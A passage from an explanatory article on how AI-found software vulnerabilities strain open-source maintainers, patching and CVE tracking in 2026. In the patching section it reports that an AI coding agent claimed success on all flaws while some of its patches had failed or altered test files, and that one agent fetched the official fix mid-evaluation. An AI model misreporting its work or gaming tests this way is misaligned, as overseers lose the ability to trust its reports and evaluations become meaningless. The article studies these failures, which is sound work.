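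Curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to submit invented reports. According to HackerOne's data, reports to curl had risen sharply over the previous year, while reports to comparable programs, such as those of Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Curl also tried taking reports through GitHub, which hosts its code, but found the tools inadequate and returned to HackerOne on March 1, without rewards.

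The reports then became better and more numerous. By April, curl was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and the share that were confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. Around 43% of the year's earlier reports described ordinary bugs, so probably more than half of the reports pointed to a real problem. In October, Stenberg wrote that fabricated reports had been practically gone since the spring.

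Ending the bounty may have helped, but better models probably explain more of the change. In an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers from more than 20 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, reported the same trend, and not all of those projects had just cancelled a bounty.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the AI-written reports he receives are typically correct, though much too wordy. Some critics of AI still tell him to ignore them, but he argues that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave users exposed.

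### Why good reports can cost more time

A maintainer can close a report once it is disproved, but a correct report requires more work. Someone has to judge how much the flaw matters, write or adapt a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, write an advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter. According to Stenberg's slides, the assessment alone takes hours to days per issue. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix itself is usually quick.

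Suppose a false report takes one hour to handle and a real vulnerability takes ten. A hundred reports containing five vulnerabilities then take 145 hours. If 16 are real, they take 244 hours. If the number of reports also doubles, as curl's did, the work rises to 488 hours, more than three times the original. Ordinary bugs would add to this, since they also need fixing.

Unlike the hours spent on fabricated reports, these hours make curl safer, but they come from the same small group of people. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described a security team of seven, several of whom usually had to look at each report. In May 2026, when more than one report was arriving a day, Stenberg wrote that he was spending nearly all his time on them and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his working hours.

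The reports are also tiring to read because they often run to hundreds of lines, repeat themselves and describe minor problems at the same length as major ones. Many concern combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg notes that an AI, unlike a user, tends to report problems that nobody has ever had.

Searching for vulnerabilities costs much less than checking the findings. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security tool vendor, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. The vendor chose this example, and a harness that tested findings before reporting them would have produced a shorter list. But even if testing had removed nine in ten, reviewing the rest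 would have cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

### Many finders, the same flaw

People who run similar models on the same public code often find the same flaws. Maintainers can receive the exact same report several days in a row, according to *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se. Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, has seen this too. Stenberg says the duplicates match in more detail than reports that people write independently ever would.

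Published fixes lead to more duplicate reports. Whenever curl announces a set of CVEs, many researchers immediately have their models look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code or for gaps in the fixes. Because they start from the same information on the same day, they are likely to find the same bugs.

Removing duplicates takes judgment, because one faulty line can cause different crashes, and reports that sound alike may concern separate flaws a few lines apart. Some systems in the AI Cyber Challenge lost real findings by merging too much. A reviewer therefore has to understand both reports before discarding one. Confidential reporting leads to more duplicates, because finders cannot see that someone else has already reported the same flaw.

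A duplicate report is a sign that attackers may find the flaw too, which is a reason to fix it sooner. Statisticians can also use the overlap between finders' reports to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

### Who does the checking

Outside firms can take much of the work off maintainers. The six firms Anthropic engaged filter out most false alarms and write the reports, but their capacity limits how fast Anthropic can disclose reviewed flaws.

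Some maintainers would rather have the raw findings. By May 2026, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports at maintainers' request, including 175 that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. By November 2, it had sent 5,087 reports in total, 3,225 of them (63%) without outside review. On its dashboard, Anthropic no longer presents a maintainer's request as the only reason for sending reports without that review, and it warns that these reports may include false positives. The maintainer is therefore now the first independent person to check the finding in most of Anthropic's reports.

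This arrangement suits an organization like Mozilla, which has paid engineers and its own test machines, and companies that search their own code. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, and its team considers the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. But a volunteer project may have nobody available. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write patches. If Anthropic agrees, known flaws stay unreported for longer, and someone else may find them in the meantime.

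Curl has tried several ways of limiting its triage work. In July 2026, it accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. Stenberg says the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work they had been neglecting. No emergency interrupted the break. He thought it unlikely that attackers had benefited from the break, but could not yet rule it out. He expected more duplicate reports than usual once reporting reopened.

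The pressure returned in the autumn, with about ten new reports arriving each day during one stretch in October, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the project responded by requiring reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws on curl's public issue tracker from October 26. Only high- and critical-severity reports stay private. The team can quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions are below high severity.

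Working in public lets outsiders help assess a report, improve the fix and look for related mistakes. It should also reduce duplicates, since finders can see what others have posted. However, attackers can read the reports before users have a fixed version, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly more time to exploit the flaws. A reporter could also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly, although Stenberg says researchers almost never understate their findings.

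Curl can't dismiss every low-severity flaw, because if the project refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organization can issue one. It has instead raised its requirements for a low-severity rating. The share of reports it confirms as vulnerabilities will therefore fall even if the reports stay just as good, so figures from late 2026 are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

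In the first week of December, OSS-Scanner sent curl another 25 findings, all rated low. The maintainers put them aside until after their next release, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. Stenberg had written in November that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

### Gold Eagle

The US government has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to coordinate some of this work nationally. An executive order required the Treasury to create it with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency and CISA. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. On July 14, 2026, the White House announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritize vulnerabilities (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

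Gold Eagle is meant to keep organizations from duplicating each other's work in scanning for and fixing flaws. An official told The Record that it would also validate findings, which engineers from industry and government would then triage and fix. Gold Eagle does not replace ordinary disclosure. The law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* quotes CISA's guidance that people should continue to use VINCE, an existing reporting platform, for traditional reports. VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon runs, is also the entry point to Gold Eagle.

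Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government has said very little about how the clearinghouse will work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told the publication that the government should restore CISA's staff and relationships rather than recreate a system it already had. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* adds that the clearinghouse will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find.

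A clearinghouse is well placed to remove duplicate reports if many finders take part, but it will probably have more trouble deciding which bugs are vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers judged the OSS-Scanner reports using their project's rules and their knowledge of how people use curl. A central team would need to learn the rules and uses of every project it handles, or leave that decision to the maintainers.

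## Writing the fix

A correct fix removes the cause of a vulnerability, keeps the program's intended behavior and fits the project's design. In the cloakroom, the attendant should start checking tickets. Turning away only the visitor who got caught would let others exploit the same flaw. Refusing to return any coats would stop the thefts, but visitors could no longer get their own coats back. Asking every visitor for a passport might work, but it would fit poorly in a theater that already prints numbered tickets.

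A patch can stop a crash and pass the existing tests but still break legitimate uses of the software. PHP's range function lists the values between two endpoints. One endpoint can be a number and the other a piece of text containing a number, which PHP converts. Because of an error in how the function sorted its inputs by type, it crashed when one endpoint was an empty list. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two patches for this bug. PHP's developers corrected the sorting. The other patch returns an error just before the crash if either endpoint isn't text, so PHP also rejects legitimate calls that mix a number with text. Both patches pass every test PHP had before the fix, and only a test that the developers added with their own patch distinguishes them.

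The faulty code can also be far from where the program crashes. In mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language, the compiler is supposed to pack long lists of arguments into an array. Because of one wrong number in its code, it sometimes left them unpacked, and mruby crashed later when another component tried to read the array. The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent tested in *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped the reported crash, but similar operations could still read memory they shouldn't, and some calls used the wrong arguments to compute a result without raising an error.

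### How AI patching systems work

A patching system usually starts with the source code, a reproducer and a crash report. It uses the report to find the functions involved, reads the code around them and works out a likely cause. The model then writes a change. The harness applies it to a copy of the project, builds the program, and runs the reproducer and the project's tests. If any step fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

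Automated repair rarely worked before language models. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) cites a finding that earlier tools produced a testable patch for only about 20% of real vulnerabilities. Under half of those patches were correct, so the tools fully fixed fewer than one vulnerability in ten.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of organizing LLM-based patching. The study used 19 Java flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge and gave each system the recent code change that had introduced the flaw, which narrows the search considerably.

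- A fixed workflow always takes the same steps in the same order. An analysis tool picks out suspicious functions, the model rewrites them, and the harness tests the result. After a failure, the sequence starts again with the error messages added.
- A single agent decides for itself what to do next, but it can use only a set of tools made for patching, such as searching, editing, undoing an edit and testing.
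- A multi-agent system divides the job among several agents. They separately collect code, explain the cause, plan the repair, write it and test it, and another agent studies failures and sends the work back to an earlier step.
- A general coding agent, here Anthropic's Claude Code, is a programming assistant that nobody designed specifically for patching. It can run ordinary commands, write its own search scripts and keep a to-do list.

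Xu and colleagues counted a flaw as fixed if the reproducer no longer caused a failure and the project's functional tests passed. The table also shows how many tokens each design used with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and AI companies charge for them.

| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens per successful fix, Sonnet 4.5 |
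|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 37,000 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 95,000 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 111,000 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 of 19 | 179,000 |

The medians are only a rough guide because they cover only flaws that at least two systems fixed, and each design succeeded on a different set of flaws. Claude Code used the most tokens, nearly five times as many as the fixed workflow, but its successful fixes took between 3 and 12 minutes. The other designs could take 20 to 30 minutes because they went through more rounds of building and testing.

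Xu and colleagues attribute Claude Code's success to its general tools. It could write a script to search the code however a particular flaw required, whereas the specialized systems were limited to the tools their designers had provided. Dividing the work among several agents did not reliably help. Each agent usually ran once on easy flaws, but on hard ones the system kept calling agents without making progress, and one ZooKeeper flaw took 60 calls.

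A lead of three fixes out of 19 could be luck, but a larger test had a similar result. Shen and colleagues gave 213 flaws in C and C++ code to several agents running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, correctly fixed 59% of them. Buttercup and RoboDuck, the systems that Trail of Bits and Theori had built for the AI Cyber Challenge, fixed 43% and 30%. Buttercup often failed to find the relevant code, and RoboDuck could give up after a patch failed to apply. Atlantis, which won the challenge, fixed 48% with a larger budget and two models. One of its components restricts every patch to a single function, a limit that suited the weaker models of early 2025 but hinders better ones.

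Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, similarly reports in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Xu and colleagues put more weight on the software, but they compared very different designs, while Team Atlanta compared four general coding agents that work in much the same way.

Claude Code also reported success on all 19 flaws. Xu and colleagues ran the tests themselves and found that three of the patches had either failed or changed the test files. A harness should run the tests itself rather than rely on the agent's report. In the ZooKeeper case, malformed input sent the program into an endless loop. Claude Code stopped after its first change without trying every input that caused the loop, and its patch did not work. The multi-agent system with GPT-5, which used 60 calls, fixed this flaw.

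### How often the patches are correct

AI agents are now very good at stopping a known crash. Three studies from 2026 also applied a stricter check, and the best agents did much worse on it.

Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests developers had written for each fix. The newest model they tried was Claude Opus 4.7, according to *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026). Shen and colleagues generated many variants of each crashing input. They also generated harmless inputs, on which the patched program had to match the output of a carefully checked reference version. Team Atlanta's researchers read all 630 patches that ten combinations of agent and model had produced for 63 flaws.

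| Study | Stricter check | Best agent stops the known crash | Best agent passes the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Developers' tests for the fix | About 90% | About 61% |
| Shen and colleagues | Related crashes and normal behavior | 97% | 59% |
| Team Atlanta | Human review | About 89% | About 71% |

The 89% is an estimate from Team Atlanta's other figures, and it also requires the project's existing tests to pass.

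These percentages don't measure how often AI patches succeed in general. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so their test is harder than ordinary work. A developer's test may require one particular output, so some patches that failed Le and colleagues' check could be reasonable alternatives. Team Atlanta's human review is the most direct check, but the team ran each combination only once.

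Agents can also get credit for copying existing fixes. On an older set of public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' own, which suggests that the models had memorized them. They therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines. In the study by Le and colleagues, one agent with web access fetched the official fix by its fourth action. A human developer would reasonably look for an existing fix too, but a newly discovered flaw doesn't have one.

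Of 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed Shen and colleagues' stricter evaluation, 41 added a narrow check near the crash and left other ways to trigger the flaw. Other agents' patches went too far. One prevented a memory error in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information from encrypted connections.

Team Atlanta's reviewers classified 145 wrong patches that had passed every automated check. The largest group, 55, changed the program's normal behavior, and 38 treated the symptom rather than the underlying flaw (a patch could fall into more than one group). In a variant of a well-known flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents allowed only certain kinds of remote lookup, but the correct fix was to turn the feature off.

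When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, the best agent's score rose only from 59% to about 62%. Newer models have helped more. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 33 of the 63 flaws in Team Atlanta's test, and by February 2026 the best combinations fixed about 45.

### The FLAWED study

The most quoted result is less encouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested AI patches for 1Password, which makes a password manager. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". Many people will know the study from the title of Bressers's (2026) podcast interview, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

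The researchers chose six serious flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. The official fix for each also had to involve several files, functions or paths through the code.

Codex with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per flaw. The researchers varied the instructions and how freely the agent could work. The agent had a single try, could check and revise its patch, or could explore as it liked. Some instructions contained wrong information about the cause or the right repair, as a real developer's might. The researchers dropped 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the agent seemed to have looked for the official fix.

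1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports results updated in October. It counted a patch as successful only if the patch closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and kept the program's behavior | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
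| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The "half" in the podcast's title corresponds to the last row. With correct guidance only, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%, and with wrong guidance it fell to 15%. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often tried to neutralize dangerous characters in the input, but it was safer to replace the component that ran the input as code.

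Trail of Bits published a critical review, which Wheeler (2026) summarizes for the Open Source Security Foundation in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. The firm found that some instructions told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test, and that the researchers had used only default reasoning settings. It counted 86% of the patches it examined as blocking the exploit supplied with the task, though it acknowledges that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. Trail of Bits also has a stake in the argument. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that the firm was OpenAI's partner in a patching program that the study criticizes, and that the researchers used to work at the firm. Hussain, also a former Trail of Bits employee, criticizes the study too, for arithmetic errors and neglect of earlier research.

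The objection about misleading instructions is fair, but they explain only part of the result, since the rate of clean fixes was just 31% even with correct guidance. The choice of flaws matters more, because all 6,080 patches address the same six flaws and the success rate varied considerably among them. The sample is therefore much smaller than it looks. The study also covers only complex repairs, a restriction that Wheeler says news summaries often left out.

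The grading adds some uncertainty because the two models graded the patches, including their own, and the researchers averaged their verdicts. There is also no human success rate for comparison. The flyingpenguin blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* makes this complaint and adds that the first human fix was also defective in the two codebases where one can check. Two cases are far too few for a baseline. The 7% of incomplete fixes that Lbath and colleagues cite comes from a much larger sample, but it covers security fixes in general, not just hard ones.

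So the study is good evidence that AI patches for complicated flaws need careful review before anyone installs them, but it doesn't show that half of all AI patches fail.

### 372 reports for one maintainer

Radare2 is an open-source toolkit for reverse-engineering compiled programs. It has more than a million lines of code, most of which a developer known as pancake maintains as a hobby. In October 2026, pancake signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, the Anthropic service that also sent reports to curl. Two weeks later, pancake received an email with 372 reports (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*).

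Each report came with a reproducer and most of what a maintainer normally has to ask for. The reports ranged from memory errors to ways to bypass radare2's sandbox. Pancake tested them and found no false positives, even though the project had already fixed everything that an OpenAI tool had found earlier in the year. The post doesn't say how many of the 372 would count as vulnerabilities under rules as strict as curl's.

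Radare2's policy is to fix and publish any known vulnerability within 24 hours, which was impossible for one person with 372 of them. Pancake's employer, the mobile security company NowSecure, set aside a couple of weeks of paid time for the work. With help from Claude Opus 5.5 and a fast, cheap DeepSeek model, pancake fixed about 200 of the vulnerabilities in four days.

That is around 50 a day. The patches that came with the reports only partly explain the speed, because many needed reworking. They treated the symptom instead of the cause, overlooked design decisions that affected the repair, or left similar bugs in nearby code. pancake doesn't say how many patches had these faults, but they are much the same ones that the patching studies found in older models.

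The last fault added work. Following up one report could turn up four more bugs, and the original 372 grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign. Pancake checked each new finding by hand. Every case also needed the usual assessment and advisory, so pancake wrote a separate program to manage the paperwork.

### Fixing your own code

Companies that repair their own software have an easier time. Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, in spring 2026. By Anthropic's count, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. By comparison, high- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source projects took two weeks to patch on average.

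Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the work. A company's engineers are paid to fix its code and can change it as soon as they see a finding. An open-source fix usually has to go through private disclosure to a volunteer, who may have a full-time job elsewhere. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a total for an unstated number of companies and the other is an average time per flaw. Anthropic also doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or whether anyone checked the fixes afterwards.

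Mozilla had paid staff to work on its fixes. Pancake, citing Mozilla, writes that more than 100 developers worked on them over about two months. One person worked through 200 flaws in Radare2 in four days, but that person knew nearly all of the code and could approve each change alone. A browser has many more parts, and a mistake in one of them could affect many more users.

### What still takes a person

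AI has sped up the steps around the decision. An agent can build the program, explain an unfamiliar function, draft a change and rerun the tests in minutes. In 1Password's study, an attempt cost $2 to $3 on average. If about one patch in four is clean, as in that study, a clean patch costs around $10 in computing. Identifying the clean patch costs more, because someone has to understand the flaw.

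Mierczuk and colleagues argue that this can cancel the savings, because confirming that a complicated patch is correct takes roughly as much knowledge as writing it. Their argument is convincing for repairs that span several parts of a program. But many vulnerabilities can be fixed by changing only one line or a few neighboring ones, and Wheeler considers AI especially good at those fixes. A maintainer who already knows the code can review such a change quickly, which fits pancake's experience.

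Other models can do some of the sorting. Team Atlanta had several agents patch the same flaw and asked another to choose among the patches that passed the automated checks. The chosen patches were right at least as often as those of the best single agent, and usually more often on the flaws where at least one agent had gone wrong. Adding more than three candidates did not reliably help. Choosing can't help when every candidate is wrong, and in Shen and colleagues' test all the agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 flaws.

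In comments to 1Password, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running the code instead of just reading it, and keeping people who know the software as the final reviewers for now. These reviewers decide what the program should do with unusual input, whether to repair a feature or remove it, and where in the code the fix belongs.

Maintainers can write some of that knowledge down. When Le and colleagues told an agent how to build and test a project, the share of crashes it stopped in C and C++ code rose by about 20 percentage points. The gain was much smaller in Go and Rust, where most projects build in a standard way. Design decisions are harder to record in advance. For example, PHP's developers didn't add the test that separates the good range patch from the bad one until they fixed the bug.

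## Releasing and installing fixes

After a maintainer adds a patch to a project's repository, several other groups may have to pass it on or install it before users are safe. For an image library, these include Linux distributors (which package free software into complete operating systems), the makers of photo apps or hospital scanners that contain the library, and finally the people who run the affected machines.

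Most of these organizations work to a schedule, so a finished fix often has to wait. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, it waits an average of two weeks when releases come every four weeks, and one week when they come every two. If the library, the distributor and the hospital each act once a month on unrelated dates, the waits add up to about 45 days on average, not counting testing.

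Each handover also adds work. The distributor has to fit the fix into older code, and sometimes misses a version that needed it. A device maker may first have to find out whether its product contains the library, and then test the new version on its hardware. Firefox has a much shorter chain because Mozilla writes the fix, releases it and delivers it straight to most users' browsers.

### Larger and more frequent updates

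Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month, on Patch Tuesday. It fixed a record 206 vulnerabilities in June 2026 and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). The October update fixed about 1,400, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. People still usually quote the July figure, as Hendrix and Faler (2026) do in *Bugmageddon?*.

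Other suppliers have shortened their cycles. Canonical, which makes the Linux distribution Ubuntu, is moving its kernel updates to a single two-week cycle. The company explains that it needs to handle the growing volume of CVEs and the demand for faster fixes, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Firefox has also followed a faster release cycle since September, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026).

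One installation can apply hundreds of fixes at once, so the work of installing an update with 1,400 fixes depends less on that number than on how many products and machines the customer has and how much testing each one needs. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, adds that the number of bugs in an update is a misleading guide to risk because some are much easier to exploit than others.

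More frequent releases can add to customers' work. A company that tests every kernel update before installing it has about 26 to test each year on a two-week cycle, compared with 13 on a four-week cycle. If it skips every second update to save time, it loses much of the benefit of the shorter cycle. Shorter cycles therefore help most where updates install automatically, as they do in most browsers.

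### What 100,000 CVEs measure

The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, by the security firm VulnCheck's count. VulnCheck had 100,222 that afternoon, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Both figures are more than double CVE.ICU's total of 48,150 for all of 2025.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the flood of CVEs to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities, but the records can't confirm this. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%. Lbath and colleagues found that under 3% of all records name an AI finder, which is only a minimum for the share found with AI.

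Some of the growth comes from changes in how organizations count. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 CVEs (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). Gamblin, one of the two forecasters, had already published the data behind the change in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026). It compared the first four months of 2026 with the same months of 2025 and found that a few issuers of CVE identifiers accounted for most of the difference.

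| Issuer | CVEs, January to April 2025 | CVEs, January to April 2026 | Gamblin's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | Assigned identifiers to older advisories that had none |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | Assigned identifiers to flaws that no other issuer had claimed |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | More reports from its community |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | Partly AI discovery |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | Fewer flaws published in WordPress plugins |

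GitHub accounted for more than half of the growth. Giving an old flaw an identifier makes it easier to track but doesn't make the software less secure. Gamblin concluded in May that the growth was "not a vulnerability explosion".

That conclusion fits the spring better than the rest of the year. Gamblin projected 5,300 to 6,200 new CVEs a month from May to December. Based on CVE.ICU's total, the actual rate up to mid-November was about 12,000 a month.

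Changes in counting may explain part of that rise too, but data from Epoch AI (2026), a research group, suggest that much of it is real. Epoch AI counted only high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large software organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux kernel project. Its count therefore excludes VulnCheck's new identifiers and GitHub's work on old advisories. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the 21 organizations had never published more than about 490 such CVEs in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

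Epoch AI's figures also have limits. The group notes that more people may simply be looking for bugs, and that organizations revise severity ratings after publication. The Linux kernel's developers also assign vulnerability identifiers very freely because they reason that almost any kernel bug affecting a running system could be a vulnerability.

The total is more surprising against some forecasts than others. FIRST's June update put CVEs 46% above expectations, based on a model that had predicted 43,757 for the year. FIRST's published February forecast had a higher median of 59,427, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). The revised forecast of 66,000 was about 11% above that median. If the recent rate continues, the year will end near the top of the February range.

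In Firefox 150, three identifiers covered 316 bugs, which shows how much a counting rule can matter. Braun and Kerschbaumer report that Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each bug of this kind, because it expects the CVE rules to change. The same bugs would now produce 316 advisories.

The growing total has also strained the National Vulnerability Database, whose staff add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. In April 2026 they were prioritizing flaws that affect critical infrastructure or have high severity scores, according to SQ Magazine. Other records may have to wait. Gamblin warns that such delays create blind spots. A scanning tool that relies on the database may not detect a company's vulnerable software if nobody has listed the affected versions.

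### Why installation takes so long

Every update is also a risk to the people who run the machines. The Linux Foundation asked 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects why they postpone fixes. The most common answer was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%), according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). While 83% were concerned about the maintenance that comes with a high volume of updates, only 44% felt prepared for it.

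Putting a person or group in charge of AI threats seems to help teams fix alerts sooner. Of the teams that had one, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. The difference may be partly due to money, since an organization that can afford such a role can probably afford more engineers too.

The best measurements of how organizations install fixes come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. They cover flaws that CISA lists in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue because attackers have already used them. Organizations have the most reason to install fixes for these flaws. More than 13,000 organizations took part, according to CyberScoop.

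| Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that organizations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a complete fix | 32 days | 43 days |

Organizations left most of these flaws at least partly unfixed, so the 43-day figure presumably covers only the fixes they finished. The median organization also had 50% more of these flaws to deal with than the year before.

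Organizations patched more in 2025 but still fell behind. Verizon's figures, as summarized by Security Point Break (2026), count a flaw once for every place it appears. Organizations proactively fixed 63.7 million of these instances, about 30% more than the year before, but the total rose from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed fell from about 17% to 12%. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) quotes Verizon's description of the trend as "a treadmill picking up speed". Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the data and sells tools for managing vulnerabilities.

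Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so AI discovery on the scale of 2026 can't explain this decline. Organizations were already falling behind on installing fixes when the number of fixes began to climb. Late installation matters because attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, more than by any other route. Abused passwords and other credentials accounted for 13%.

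Large companies can respond by hiring. Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help fix vulnerabilities that Mythos and other models had found. They joined roughly 3,000 technical staff already doing this work (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). The contractors probably did more than install other companies' updates, since they worked on "patches and other fixes" (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*).

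The cost of Bank of America's patching is unclear. Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) attributes hundreds of millions of dollars in expenses to the patching. But CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026) explains that the bank's figure of more than $200 million also includes work to correct its controls against money laundering, and that its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, did not separate the two. Moynihan hired the contractors because he feared the bank could not get through the findings quickly enough, and he expects the cost to fall after the first wave. Most organizations couldn't hire on this scale, and a small hospital may have one administrator for everything.

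### Choosing what to install first

An organization that can't install every fix at once has to choose which to install first. A severity score mainly describes how bad an attack could be. It doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting the flaw or could reach the organization's copy of the software. A critical flaw on a machine with no network connection can usually wait longer than a moderate one that attackers are using against public websites. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, therefore recommends considering severity together with evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the affected machines and the likely damage to the business.

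CISA's catalogue supplies some of that evidence. It had 1,587 entries at the start of May 2026, when about 330,000 CVEs had a score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Gamblin called a CVE "actionable" if it was in CISA's catalogue or had an EPSS score above 10%. By that test, Gamblin expected that only about 69 of the 10,800 CVEs GitHub and VulnCheck would publish from May to December would need prompt attention.

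This is why FIRST's forecasters believe that a team that sorts vulnerabilities by exploitability does not have to grow as fast as the CVE total (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). Attackers have so far exploited AI-found flaws about as often as other flaws, which supports sorting both kinds by exploitability.

The method has weaknesses. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after attackers have exploited it. EPSS can flag a flaw earlier, but it is trained on past attacks, so its predictions could become too low if AI makes it easy to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore. Neither source usually covers flaws in software that a company wrote for itself, because those flaws rarely receive a CVE.

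A short list of urgent flaws doesn't guarantee that organizations will install the fixes quickly. CISA's catalogue is such a list, and the organizations in Verizon's data completely fixed only about a quarter of the flaws on it. Better sorting saves time on the other 99% of flaws, but someone still has to test the urgent updates and restart the machines.

### How a fix can help attackers

A published fix reveals the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. Suppose the theater whose cloakroom attendants don't check tickets belongs to a chain, and the head office announces that attendants must start checking them. Anyone who reads the announcement learns of the flaw and can exploit it at a branch that hasn't made the change yet.

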